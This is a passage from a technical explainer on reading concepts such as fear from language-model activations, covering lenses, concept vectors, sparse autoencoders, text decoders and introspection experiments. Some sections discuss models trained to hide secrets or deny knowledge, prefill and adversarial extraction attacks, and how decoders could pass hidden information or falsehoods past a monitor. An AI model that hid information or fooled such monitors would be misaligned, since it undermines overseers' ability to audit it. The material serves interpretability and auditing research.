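A model has one J-lens vector for each token in its vocabulary, which is more vectors than its activations have dimensions. A researcher could build practically any activation by adding and subtracting enough of these vectors, so saying that an activation "contains" the fear vector in this sense would mean very little.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time and no subtraction. The J-space consists of the activations that can be written as

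a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

where the v's are J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. For a real activation, an algorithm searches for the combination that comes closest. That combination is the activation's J-space component, and the rest lies outside the J-space.

To get the figure of 25, the researchers added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the match less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. Beyond what random directions explained, these vectors together accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. This means that most of the variation lies outside the word directions active at the time. *J-Space* cautions against reading the 10% as a share of the model's dimensions or information.

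Dehaene and Naccache doubt that 25 active vectors amount to 25 concepts, because the method extracts tokens, many of which are redundant or describe different aspects of one thing. They suggest thinking of the contents as a single "state of mind". An experiment with lists of 80 words supports this view. After the model read only "shark", its readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the words in a list were unrelated, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers, and one or two in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, the readout contained nearly all 80 after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read.

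So a readout with "fear", "dread", "panic" and "terror" near the top is probably one finding, not four. "Panic" in that list doesn't show that the model represents panic in particular, just as "whale" didn't show that the model had read about a whale.

### Most of a concept vector lies outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a concept a list of words captures. They built concept vectors as Lindsey had, from one request per concept, and split each vector into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of the variance. Because variance is proportional to the square of length, this component is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

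To find out which part matters for what the model reports, they asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Before it answered, they exchanged the representation of its choice, say soccer, for that of another item, say rugby. They used only items that had not been among its ten likeliest answers and counted how often the substitute reached the top five:

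| What they exchanged | Substitute among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, so the small component's advantage did not come from being larger. This scaling could have put the remainder at a disadvantage, since it is normally much longer. But in a second experiment, where they injected each part and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought, the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

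Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values, so that later layers could not write the new concept back into the J-space, the remainder's effect on the answer fell to zero.

The division is less sharp in reasoning. On 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the J-space component of that step changed the answer to match the new step in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but only 6% when the J-lens coordinates were held fixed.

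If the concept vector for fear splits in the same way, a list of words reflects the part that lets the model report fear and leaves out more than nine tenths of the vector. Gurnee and colleagues give examples such as sports, countries and animals, so the proportions for emotions could differ. Some of the remainder may also be unrelated to the concept, because a vector built from one request per concept includes whatever is specific to that request. But it can't all be irrelevant, since the probes for Python code and verb tense worked without their J-space component.

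A representation outside the J-space still adds to the readout's scores, but its contribution is spread thinly across thousands of words, and the top-ranked words may be unrelated to it. Gurnee and colleagues found this for an internal feature that responds to section headings in academic papers. An activation carrying a sense of threat in this form could produce an ordinary list of words. The absence of "fear" from that list is evidence that the model was not ready to put fear into words at that token and layer, but much weaker evidence that it was not representing fear.

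### Blind spots in a list of words

The lens has one direction per token, so it has no entry for a concept whose name takes several tokens. In a scenario where Claude came across material for blackmail, "blackmail" showed up only as "black". "Stage fright" would at best appear as "stage" and "fright", perhaps far apart in the list, and "claustrophobia" as an opening fragment that few people would recognise. On 126 reasoning questions where the unspoken concept was one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens's success rate fell sharply as the names got longer.

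To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote passages that led up to it without using it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of those passages and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for the word, μ is the average over all words, and Σ describes how activations vary across the passages. Multiplying by the inverse plays down directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and the small term λI keeps the calculation stable. A template for "claustrophobia" would thus be the direction that best separates passages about to say the word from other passages. The template lens did about equally well on names of every length. However, it takes a few hundred runs of the model per word, sometimes skips ahead as the tuned lens does, and puts certain words near the top of many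 lists for no apparent reason.

Their "oracle lens" produces short phrases, such as "that's dangerous!" for the message about the Tylenol overdose. It requires fine-tuning two additional models, which takes far more compute than multiplying by a matrix.

The lens may not work for a concept even if it has a single-token name. In another experiment, the researchers swapped J-lens vectors within four categories (countries, number words, months and animals) and checked whether the model's answers to factual questions changed to match. 42 of 48 answers did for countries, but none of 48 did for number words at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "four" may not line up with the vector for the word "four". The experiment did not test emotions, so it doesn't show how well swaps would work for them.

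Synonyms and translations cause a different problem because they split one concept among many vocabulary entries. "Fear", "afraid", "scared" and the Spanish "miedo" each get their own score. A prompt in one language can also produce words in another. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers beside the Chinese answer. The list of fear words should therefore include translations as well as synonyms, although a longer list produces more hits by chance. Gurnee and colleagues advised an automated investigator to look for families of words, and to trust an idea more if it recurred across several layers or neighbouring tokens.

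*J-Space* lists words with more than one meaning among the weaknesses of the method. The word "panic" in the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 may be an example. It looks like an emotional reaction to failing at the task, but it could also be a technical term, because the task was to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, and programmers call a fatal kernel error a "kernel panic". The word appeared at a moment that fits the emotional reading, but the list alone is not enough to show which meaning is correct.

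A list also leaves out how its words are related. "Woman", "bear" and "fear" could mean that the woman fears the bear or that the bear fears the woman, and they would also fit a scene in which the woman shows no fear. This limitation affected an automated investigator that had to judge claims about what Claude was representing. One claim was that the model had noticed it was achieving a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator called suggestive but inconclusive. On this claim, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lists and 10 with full-sentence descriptions of the same activations. However, the comparison favored the descriptions because the correct answers came from such descriptions.

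Some lists make no sense, even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these lists reflect noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or content that people fail to recognise, and they have not measured how often such lists occur. If the list at "ook" consists of fragments with no visible theme, the researcher should record it as unreadable and count it separately from trials where the list was readable but did not include fear.

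## Finding fear with concept vectors, sparse features and text decoders

A word list can only show content that the model has a word for. A researcher looking for fear in particular can instead record the activations that fear usually produces, then check whether the activation at "ook" resembles them.

### Building a fear vector

The simplest method compares two averages:

fear vector = mean activation on fear prompts − mean activation on prompts about other concepts

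Lindsey's vector for "aquariums" is an example. The researcher then scores each new activation by its cosine similarity with the vector.

The scores can mislead anyone who expects a strong concept to score close to 1. Suppose that activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 4) on fear prompts and (1, 4) on other prompts. The fear vector would be (2, 0). The shared second number drops out of the vector but stays in every activation, where it lowers the cosine by making the activation longer. With a shared number of 50, the scores almost vanish:

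| Shared number | Cosine on fear prompts | Cosine on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Fear adds the same amount to the activation in both rows. Real activations contain much besides any one concept, so small cosines are normal. The prompts without fear also score above zero, so a fear score means little without a score from another prompt to compare it with.

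Sofroniew and colleagues used a more careful version of this method to find the "afraid" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the method on Gemma 2 27B, an open-weights model trained only to predict text. Claude wrote 205,200 stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be established, then took the difference of means as in the original study. To remove variation unrelated to emotion, he ran the model on neutral dialogues, found the directions that explained half the variance in its activations, and removed them from every emotion vector.

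Gemma's vectors had much the same structure as Claude's. Their main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.81 for Claude's. This suggests that emotion vectors are not unique to Claude or to models trained as assistants. But Claude wrote all the stories, so the vectors describe how Gemma represents emotion in Claude's fiction.

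A linear probe needs the same kind of labelled examples but uses them differently. It learns a weight for each number in the activation, along with a constant b, and estimates

probability of fear = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w until the probe separates the fear examples from the others as well as possible. The difference of means ignores how much activations vary within each group, whereas a probe can give less weight to a number that differs between the groups but also varies widely inside them.

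This flexibility usually makes a probe more accurate on text like its training examples, but it also lets the probe rely on patterns unrelated to fear. An activation in Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred texts can easily learn their quirks. Its accuracy therefore needs to be checked against controls such as random labels and untrained networks. The classifier for hidden emotions that scored 76% in Claude probably had this problem. In the copying trial, the probe is also applied to a sentence about a painting, which is very different from a collection of frightening stories, so "90% fear" may not mean the same thing as it did in training. A concept vector doesn't give a calibrated probability, so it avoids this second problem, but it still needs a comparison prompt.

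### What else the vector might measure

A fear vector points towards everything that the fear prompts share and the comparison prompts lack, which may include a good deal besides fear.

If every prompt contains the word "fear", the vector may respond to the word rather than the concept. Another researcher ran into this problem when repeating Lindsey's copying experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Vectors built from requests like "Tell me about blood" could barely distinguish unrelated text from text that was about a concept but never named it. Vectors built from the concept word's own tokens in four short sentences did better.

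Story-based vectors seem less tied to the emotion word. Hollowell ran the Gemma 2 vectors over documents outside the training stories. Even when a document contained the vector's own emotion word, the strongest activation fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. A fear score that peaks on "the" may therefore be genuine, and the peak token is a poor guide to what the vector represents.

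The vector could also pick up the topic. If the frightening prompts are set in dark car parks and the others in meadows, a vector for "dark car park" would separate them. Sofroniew and colleagues guarded against this by writing stories about the same 100 topics for every emotion, so the topics cancel out in the subtraction.

Negative mood is harder to remove, because the result depends on what the researcher subtracts. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) discusses a pain direction that Tagliabue and colleagues extracted from 25 open models. The direction initially seemed almost unrelated to fear, with a cosine of 0.12, when they subtracted a mixture of control sentences that included the fear sentences. Subtracting the fear sentences pushes the pain direction away from fear regardless of what the model represents. The cosine rose to 0.58 when they used a common neutral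 baseline instead.

A fear vector also depends on what is subtracted. Subtracting neutral text leaves in whatever fear shares with sadness and anger. Subtracting other emotions keeps mostly what sets fear apart, so the vector may miss a general sense that something is wrong if that is all the model represents. Both vectors are valid, but a low score means something different on each.

Finally, the fear may be someone other than the model's. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to what the model is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily track the character's emotion, and may return to representing Claude's own response at the end. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises the study as also finding that Claude represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's,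 and that the present-speaker directions overlap with those from the stories. So if "afraid" scores high after the scene with the bear, we can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects the woman's fear or the assistant's alarm. The score could also fall as soon as the model starts copying the sentence about the painting.

### Fear in text that never names it

Removing the emotion words from a text may not be enough to show that a vector measures more than vocabulary, because other words can still suggest the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues excluded emotion words from the start by telling Claude never to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms in a story. A frightening story written this way can still mention footsteps, locked doors and held breath.

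Barenholtz used static word embeddings to measure how well this remaining vocabulary identifies the emotion. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors over each story, which discards word order and uses no language model. The original stories are not public, so the test used stories about 12 emotions that a different model had written under the same ban. On topics held out from training, the averages identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The static vectors for the emotions' names, with no training on stories, got 28–33% right.

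If averaged word vectors can do this, decoding fear from a story that never mentions it is weak evidence that the model has inferred that someone is afraid. Language models may do more than the averages, and Barenholtz found clear advantages for them on several tests, but successful decoding alone would not show that they do.

A better test changes the danger but barely changes the words, as the Tylenol messages do. Sofroniew and colleagues found that as the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, while the "calm" vector became less active. Averaged word vectors are not suited to this test. Barenholtz says such graded scenarios and steering are the most promising places to look for evidence about the model itself.

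Hollowell's results suggest that fear's arousal, meaning how agitated or calm the emotion is, might depend more on context than its unpleasantness does. In Gemma 2, the fixed vectors assigned to tokens before any processing had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness. For arousal, the correlation was only 0.18 at that point and rose to 0.67 two thirds of the way through the network. Fear and sadness are both unpleasant but differ in arousal, so telling them apart may require more context than telling either from joy. However, Hollowell does not count the arousal result as a replication because it held only with the full set of 171 emotions and in the later layers.

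In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested six small and medium-sized models on 96 short scenes that convey an emotion through circumstances and behaviour alone. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate and a small urn. The scenes cover eight emotions, including terror, each in three topic areas. Keeman scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In every model, probes separated emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly within roughly the first third of the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder, and scores on this task were lower than on text that contained emotion words, by 1–2% in the larger models and 5–7% in the smallest one.

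Keeman then copied activations from one text into the model's processing of another. In all 17 pairs tested, copying from a text about rage into a scene of grief helped the model recognise *grief*. Keeman infers that the copied activations carried a general signal of emotional significance rather than a particular emotion. A probe trained on frightening and neutral scenes may therefore detect emotional significance of any kind, not just fear.

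*Whether, Not Which* goes further and claims to have refuted the idea that such circuits only spot keywords. The experiment shows that the models don't need obvious emotion words. But the check for leftover keywords used lists of only about 20 to 25 terms per emotion, while static embeddings draw on every word in the text. The probe mistook none of Keeman's 24 vivid but neutral stories for emotional ones, so vividness doesn't explain the result, but the vocabulary of loss and danger still could. Keeman released the scenes, so running Barenholtz's word averages on them would show how much of the result vocabulary alone can explain. Keeman also wrote all the scenes alone, and no independent panel confirmed which emotion each one conveys.

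*Do LLMs “Feel”?* studies how a model expresses emotion. It keeps all emotion words out of the input texts and guides the model to express different emotions in response, to separate the mechanism of expression from the content of the input. This can show how a model produces frightened text, but a model copying a neutral sentence may not use that mechanism.

The only experiment devoted entirely to fear is an amateur one from April 2026 on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Its author wrote 40 pairs of frightening and calm situations, described without emotion words, such as standing at the edge of a rooftop and standing at the edge of a meadow. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of situation gave a candidate fear direction at each of the model's 12 layers. On 10 held-out pairs, this direction completely separated the frightening situations from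 the calm ones at every layer. The reported effects were large, with the means 1.50 to 1.86 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d).

Complete separation is hard to reconcile with an effect size of 1.86, because bell-shaped distributions 1.86 standard deviations apart would still overlap by about a third. The mismatch suggests outliers, an unusual sample, or an effect size calculated on other prompts. The success of the first layer is also a warning sign, since that layer has had little chance to combine words into a situation. Individual words such as "midnight" and "rooftop" may have been enough to separate the prompts. The author acknowledges that the direction could represent arousal, threat or something about physical locations instead of fear.

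Adding the direction at layer 7 had no clear effect on behaviour. The prompt asked whether to tell a roommate about reading their private messages by accident. At a strength of 5, GPT-2 stayed roughly on topic but drifted into a story of romantic betrayal. At 10 it repeated statements about being confused, and at 15 about being angry. Subtracting the direction made the text incoherent immediately. GPT-2 tends to get stuck in loops after almost any disturbance, so adding a vector is a poor test of whether it uses fear, and this result doesn't rule that out.

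Little of this work has been peer reviewed. Stanford's Luo Lab cites the study by Sofroniew and colleagues as a preprint, and the papers by Hollowell, Barenholtz and Keeman are also preprints. The GPT-2 experiment and the Gemma 3 replication are blog posts. *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is the exception.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

To build a concept vector, the researcher has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from a model's activations without a list of concepts, and approximates each activation as

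h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n, with every f ≥ 0 and most of them 0

The d's are the learned directions, c is a constant vector, and each f is the strength of one feature, or latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of active latents small. The J-space also allows only a few directions and no subtraction, but its directions come from words in the vocabulary. A latent can in principle stand for something with no name, such as the tension before bad news.

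Latents come without labels, so researchers or another language model look at the text that activates a latent and write a label for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. For example, a latent labelled "fear" because it responds to horror stories might also respond to "I'm afraid we're closed on Mondays".

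A researcher can select fear latents by measuring how much more active each latent is on the word "fear" than on baseline words, and keeping the ones with the largest difference. The Gemma 3 replication used this method with 99 baseline words and kept up to five latents per concept. It also discarded latents that responded strongly to 100 control words, since such latents were probably reacting to the prompt's format.

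This procedure can go wrong in several ways. Sometimes no latent passes the filter, which makes the concept look absent from the model. For "blood", one selected latent was labeled as being about ancestry and lineage, presumably because of phrases like "royal blood". Latents from early layers mostly responded to the word itself, so they were of little use on sentences that did not contain it. The first selection method guaranteed a baseline of zero, which would have made any activity under the "think" prompt look impressive.

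A latent chosen for its response to the word "fear" may also be the wrong one for the scene with the bear, which might activate latents for wild animals, physical danger or suspense. It is safer to select latents on two separate sets of text, one that names fear and one that only conveys it. It is also safer to fix the list before looking at the copying trials, because choosing latents that are active under "think about fear" and then reporting that activity as a finding would be circular.

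### Decoders that write sentences

A text decoder turns an activation into ordinary sentences, so it can express relations that a word list or a single score cannot. Patchscopes (2024), one of the first such methods, takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it into a second prompt designed to make the model describe or repeat whatever is at that position. The model does its own decoding, without extra training.

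LatentQA, also from 2024, trains a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers about them. Activation oracles, from 2025, broaden the training to many kinds of tasks, so a researcher can ask about properties the training did not cover. But a question can suggest an answer. A decoder asked "What is the model afraid of?" may name something even if the activation contains no fear.

Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, avoid leading questions by pairing two models. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will be less accurate.

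*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the range of the reward. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a perpendicular vector and −4 for one that points the opposite way. These values correspond to

reward = −2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the original activation and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because its choice of words is a random draw that the researchers cannot differentiate through.

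This reward does not require the description to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* explains that it does not require readable text either. In principle, the two models could pass information through odd word choices that mean nothing to a reader. The descriptions stay in fluent English because the verbaliser starts from a model that already writes it, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting away from that model.

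*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well the reconstruction separates true descriptions from false ones. The true description gave a better reconstruction than a description of another activation in all 320 comparisons. It did better than fluent descriptions with one, two or four falsified claims only 56–64% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, and the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the real activation, so small falsehoods had almost no effect on the verbaliser's reconstruction score.

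Suppose a decoder describes the activation at "ook" as a passage about a frightened child hiding from a storm. The description probably captures something that distinguishes this activation from others. But the child and the storm could be made up, and a description with a dog instead of the child might have earned the same reward. The fear would be more credible if it appeared in the descriptions of several tokens while the other details changed.

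A decoder may also copy the text it is supposed to interpret. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. On average, its descriptions contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied word for word from the document, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, against about 80% for the full system. The researchers did not see this as a major problem on their evaluations. In a fear experiment, though, a description decoded from the frightening scene may only repeat the scene. The sentence the model copies is a better place to read activations, since it contains nothing frightening to quote.

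### The copying experiment on Gemma 3 27B

The 2026 replication of Lindsey's experiment applied a concept vector, sparse autoencoder latents and a text decoder to the same task. It was a course project that cost about $60 to run. It tested Gemma 3 27B with Lindsey's 50 sentences and 50 concept words, which do not include "fear".

Besides the "think" and "don't think" prompts, the author used a third prompt that contained only the instruction to write the sentence, with no concept mentioned. The author could then compare the score for "blood" after either of the first two prompts with its score on the same sentence when blood had never come up. The full set had 2,500 trials for each of the "think" and "don't think" instructions and 50 with no concept mentioned.

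In 712 of the 2,500 "think" trials, Gemma's output differed from the sentence it was supposed to copy, usually because it had added the concept. Only four "don't think" trials had errors, and in each one Gemma avoided a forbidden word that appeared in the sentence. When told not to think about snow, it changed "covered with snow" to "covered with white". For bread, it changed fresh bread baking in the oven to "warm material" in a "heated compartment".

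The author excluded all of these trials, which left 1,784 complete pairs of concept and sentence. Gemma may well have represented the concept most strongly in the excluded pairs, in which case leaving them out would make the measured effect too small. The exclusion is still necessary, because finding dust in the activations is unsurprising when the output contains the word "dust".

In the remaining trials, the cosine with the concept vector was higher under "think" than under the other two conditions. The difference was small, appearing at about layer 30 of 62 and levelling off above layer 40. The author also scored the activations against the vectors for 99 baseline concepts. The scores for all three conditions lay almost entirely within one standard deviation of the baseline mean, whereas in Claude both the "think" and the "don't think" scores had been outside that range.

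The other instruments gave much clearer results. The selected sparse latents were active under "think" and almost never under "don't think", most strongly at layer 40. The author checked only a few of the selections by hand, so gives no overall figures for them.

For the decoder, the author took a ready-made natural-language autoencoder for layer 41 and decoded every token of the output for 8 concepts and 16 sentences. GPT-4.1 then judged how clearly each description referred to the concept, on a scale from 0 to 100:

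| Judge's score | No mention | Don't think | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.04 | 1.2 | 54.4 |
| Average of each trial's highest-scoring token | 0.2 | 10.3 | 91.4 |

Every "think" trial had at least one token whose description clearly expressed the concept. In one trial, Gemma was instructed to think about blood while copying "They watched the sunset from the rooftop". The decoder got the concept right but invented the text around it, describing a lyrical meditation on blood and mortality and quoting a phrase about a crimson stain. Without the "think" instruction, the decoder described the same token as part of a grammar or sentence-completion exercise, which is close to the truth.

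The concept was strongest at particular tokens, as in Claude. Lindsey had seen no obvious pattern in Claude's spikes, but Gemma's fell on words such as "the", "of" and "in", after which the concept word could plausibly come next. For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". The sparse latents peaked at the same tokens.

So part of what the instruments detected may have been a candidate for the next word that the model didn't write. The 712 altered sentences fit that explanation, because in those trials the model did write the candidate. It would still be a representation of the concept, but closer to a tendency to write "blood" than to a background thought. If fear behaved the same way in Gemma, the best places to look in the sentence about the painting would be "The" and "on the", and "ook" would be among the worst, since hardly anything except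 "edly" can follow it.

### Why the instruments disagree about size

The author concludes that the effect is real and large, and that the concept vector is the crudest of the three instruments. There is good evidence that the effect is real, since all three instruments give much higher scores for "think" than for "don't think". It is less clear that the effect is large, because the three scales have no common unit.

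The cosine divides by the length of the whole activation, so anything in it besides the concept lowers the score. A sparse latent ignores most of that other content and stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. For example, a latent that outputs the amount by which the cosine exceeds 0.05 would turn the cosines of 0.06 and 0.02 from the example above into 0.01 and 0, which looks like the difference between present and absent. The decoder exaggerates the contrast further, because a sentence either mentions blood or doesn't, and the judge scores how clearly it does. Mean scores of 54.4 and 1.2 therefore don't show that the activation represented blood 45 times as strongly.

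The wide bands also don't rule out an effect. They show how much scores vary between concepts, and some concept vectors score higher than others on almost any text. Suppose these offsets spread the baseline scores between −0.05 and 0.05, and "think about blood" raises the score for blood from 0.010 to 0.025. The new score is still well inside the band, but if a similar rise occurs with nearly every sentence, the instruction clearly has an effect. Comparing each trial with its own no-mention version reveals the effect because the offset cancels out.

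Both comparisons are valid. A researcher can use the paired difference to check whether the instruction changed the activations, and the band to check whether they could pick out blood from a single activation without knowing the prompt. With this vector on Gemma, they could not. The band is the relevant comparison for someone searching for fear in a single unlabelled activation.

The disagreement may come partly from the samples, because the decoder was given only 8 of the 50 concepts. The quality of the vector also matters. The author found weaker effects with Lindsey's original recipe than with the version based on the concept word's own tokens, and a vector made from frightening stories might work better or worse than either. A small cosine for fear would therefore be a reason to try another vector or instrument before concluding that the representation is weak.

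### Why "don't think" left so little in Gemma

In most Claude models, the concept remained above baseline even when the models were prompted not to think about it. In Gemma, "don't think" was barely distinguishable from no mention, with a gap at most a tenth as large as the one between "think" and no mention.

Low sensitivity doesn't fully explain the difference, because if the cosine registered every effect more faintly in Gemma, both gaps would have shrunk by about the same factor. Model size doesn't fully explain it either. Ramnauth and Scassellati found clear traces of forbidden concepts in a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, although their largest effects were at the words of the prompt, and the Gemma experiment measured only the copied sentence.

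Some of the difference may come from the baselines. Lindsey compared the target concept's score with the scores of unrelated concepts, while the Gemma experiment compared it with the same concept's score on a prompt that never mentioned it. A concept whose vector scores slightly high on any text would look present by Lindsey's measure and absent by the Gemma measure. This could explain the difference for a few individual words, but probably not for an average over 50.

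The author is unsure of the cause but suggests that Gemma may just be very good at not thinking about concepts with this particular prompt. The altered sentences suggest that Gemma may instead treat both instructions as being about what to write, though nobody has tested this. It often added dust to the sentence when told to think about dust, and it removed the snow already there when told not to think about snow. If "don't think about blood" mainly makes "blood" less likely as the next word, it would remove the peaks at "the" and "of", where the concept was strongest.

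A "mention only" prompt would help to show whether Gemma is suppressing the word. If "Blood is a common English word" leaves as little trace in the copied sentence as "don't think" does, Gemma isn't suppressing anything, and its attention doesn't carry stray words from the prompt as far as Claude's does. If the mention leaves a clear trace and the prohibition removes it, Gemma can suppress a word when told to, which most of the Claude models could not do.

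## Getting a model to report what it withholds

A researcher who distrusts every readout can ask the model instead. After the copying trial, though, the model could take its answer from the instruction, so a fair test needs a concept that is in the model but not in its text. To set this up, some researchers train a model to keep a secret. Others add a concept vector to the activations while the model reads an unrelated prompt.

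### Models trained to keep a secret

In the game Taboo, players describe a word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play it, each with a different secret noun (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). In the training conversations, the assistant gave hints and the user guessed wrongly or asked for another hint. The noun never appeared, so each copy had to infer it from the hints.

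The researchers then tried to recover the nouns. Black-box methods use only the model's input and output text, while white-box methods read its activations.

| Method | Secrets found within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% |
| Starting the reply with words like "My secret word is", before any hints | 15% |
| The same, after three rounds of the game | 70% |
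| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top latent | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five latents | 55% |

The most successful method used a separate model, Gemma 3 12B, to guess the secret from the hints. It did not ask for the secret or look inside the network. Without that result for comparison, the logit lens's 75% might suggest that only the activations could provide the information. The lens also had an advantage, since five words per attempt allow up to 50 candidates for each secret.

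An overlapping team then tried a wider range of secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model:

- A taboo model, again based on Gemma 2 9B, gave hints about "gold", "moon" or "flag".
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed an extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish, which the prompt contained only in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits.
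- Another version of Gemma 2 9B gave answers suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor, guessing the secret from one exchange and the output of one method. When the exchange was a direct attempt to extract the secret, the best methods made the model being audited continue a sentence that the researchers had started. The researchers either began its reply with "My secret is:" or had it write the user's next message, beginning with "Yes, it's:". Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and for gender, although random guessing would get gender right half the time.

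Almost nothing worked on the taboo model, which usually completed the sentence with a wrong word such as "secret". The success rate rose sharply when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. They suggest that training had suppressed the English token "gold" but left the concept intact.

The white-box methods helped the auditor most when the model was answering ordinary questions. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be active. A researcher who asks "What are you hiding?" and then reads the activations may be looking at the wrong tokens. As a control, the team took readouts from the original models, which had no secrets. Those readouts didn't help the auditor, except slightly with Base64, which the original Llama could already decode to some extent.

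These results may not carry over to a model that thinks about fear on request. A taboo model needs its word to produce a good hint, whereas a model doesn't need the concept of fear to copy a sentence about a painting. Training on a narrow topic can also leave traces in a model's activations on any text. In an earlier draft of the study, the taboo and gender models had seen no unrelated conversations in training, and the white-box methods looked unrealistically effective on the taboo model. The team fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated data. A prompt leaves no such traces because it changes no weights. The Llama model is the closest of the three to the copying trial because its secret is in the prompt.

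### Injecting a thought and asking about it

The injected-thought experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* require no special training. Lindsey first told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations. He then asked it about injected thoughts, adding the concept vector from just before the question until the end of the reply.

A reply counted towards the 20% success rate of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 only if it reported the detection before mentioning the concept. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so it may also do well with "fear". Only the production models avoided false alarms. Some variants trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect thoughts when there were none, and the base models had no net success.

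The wording of the question matters too. When Lindsey asked "What are you thinking about?", the newer models often named the injected concept. He gives these answers less weight, because adding a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" even if it hasn't detected the concept. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only two of the 50 replies suggested the model had detected the injected concept.

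In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The results depended heavily on the layer where they injected the vector, so the table gives the range across layers, excluding incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect a thought | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
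| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

An independent researcher who also tested Llama 3.1 405B in 2026 reported no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. The model wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept when the injection was weak, and named it in the middle of nonsense when the injection was strong. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability to report injected concepts comes from Anthropic's particular post-training.

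The positive results on the same Llama model cast doubt on that conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald got their best Llama results at layer 30 and their lowest detection rate at layer 70. The failed replication used layers 70, 84, 90 and 100, so it may have missed the layers where the effect is strong. It also covered only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", on a version of the model with reduced numerical precision.

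### Why the default answer is "no"

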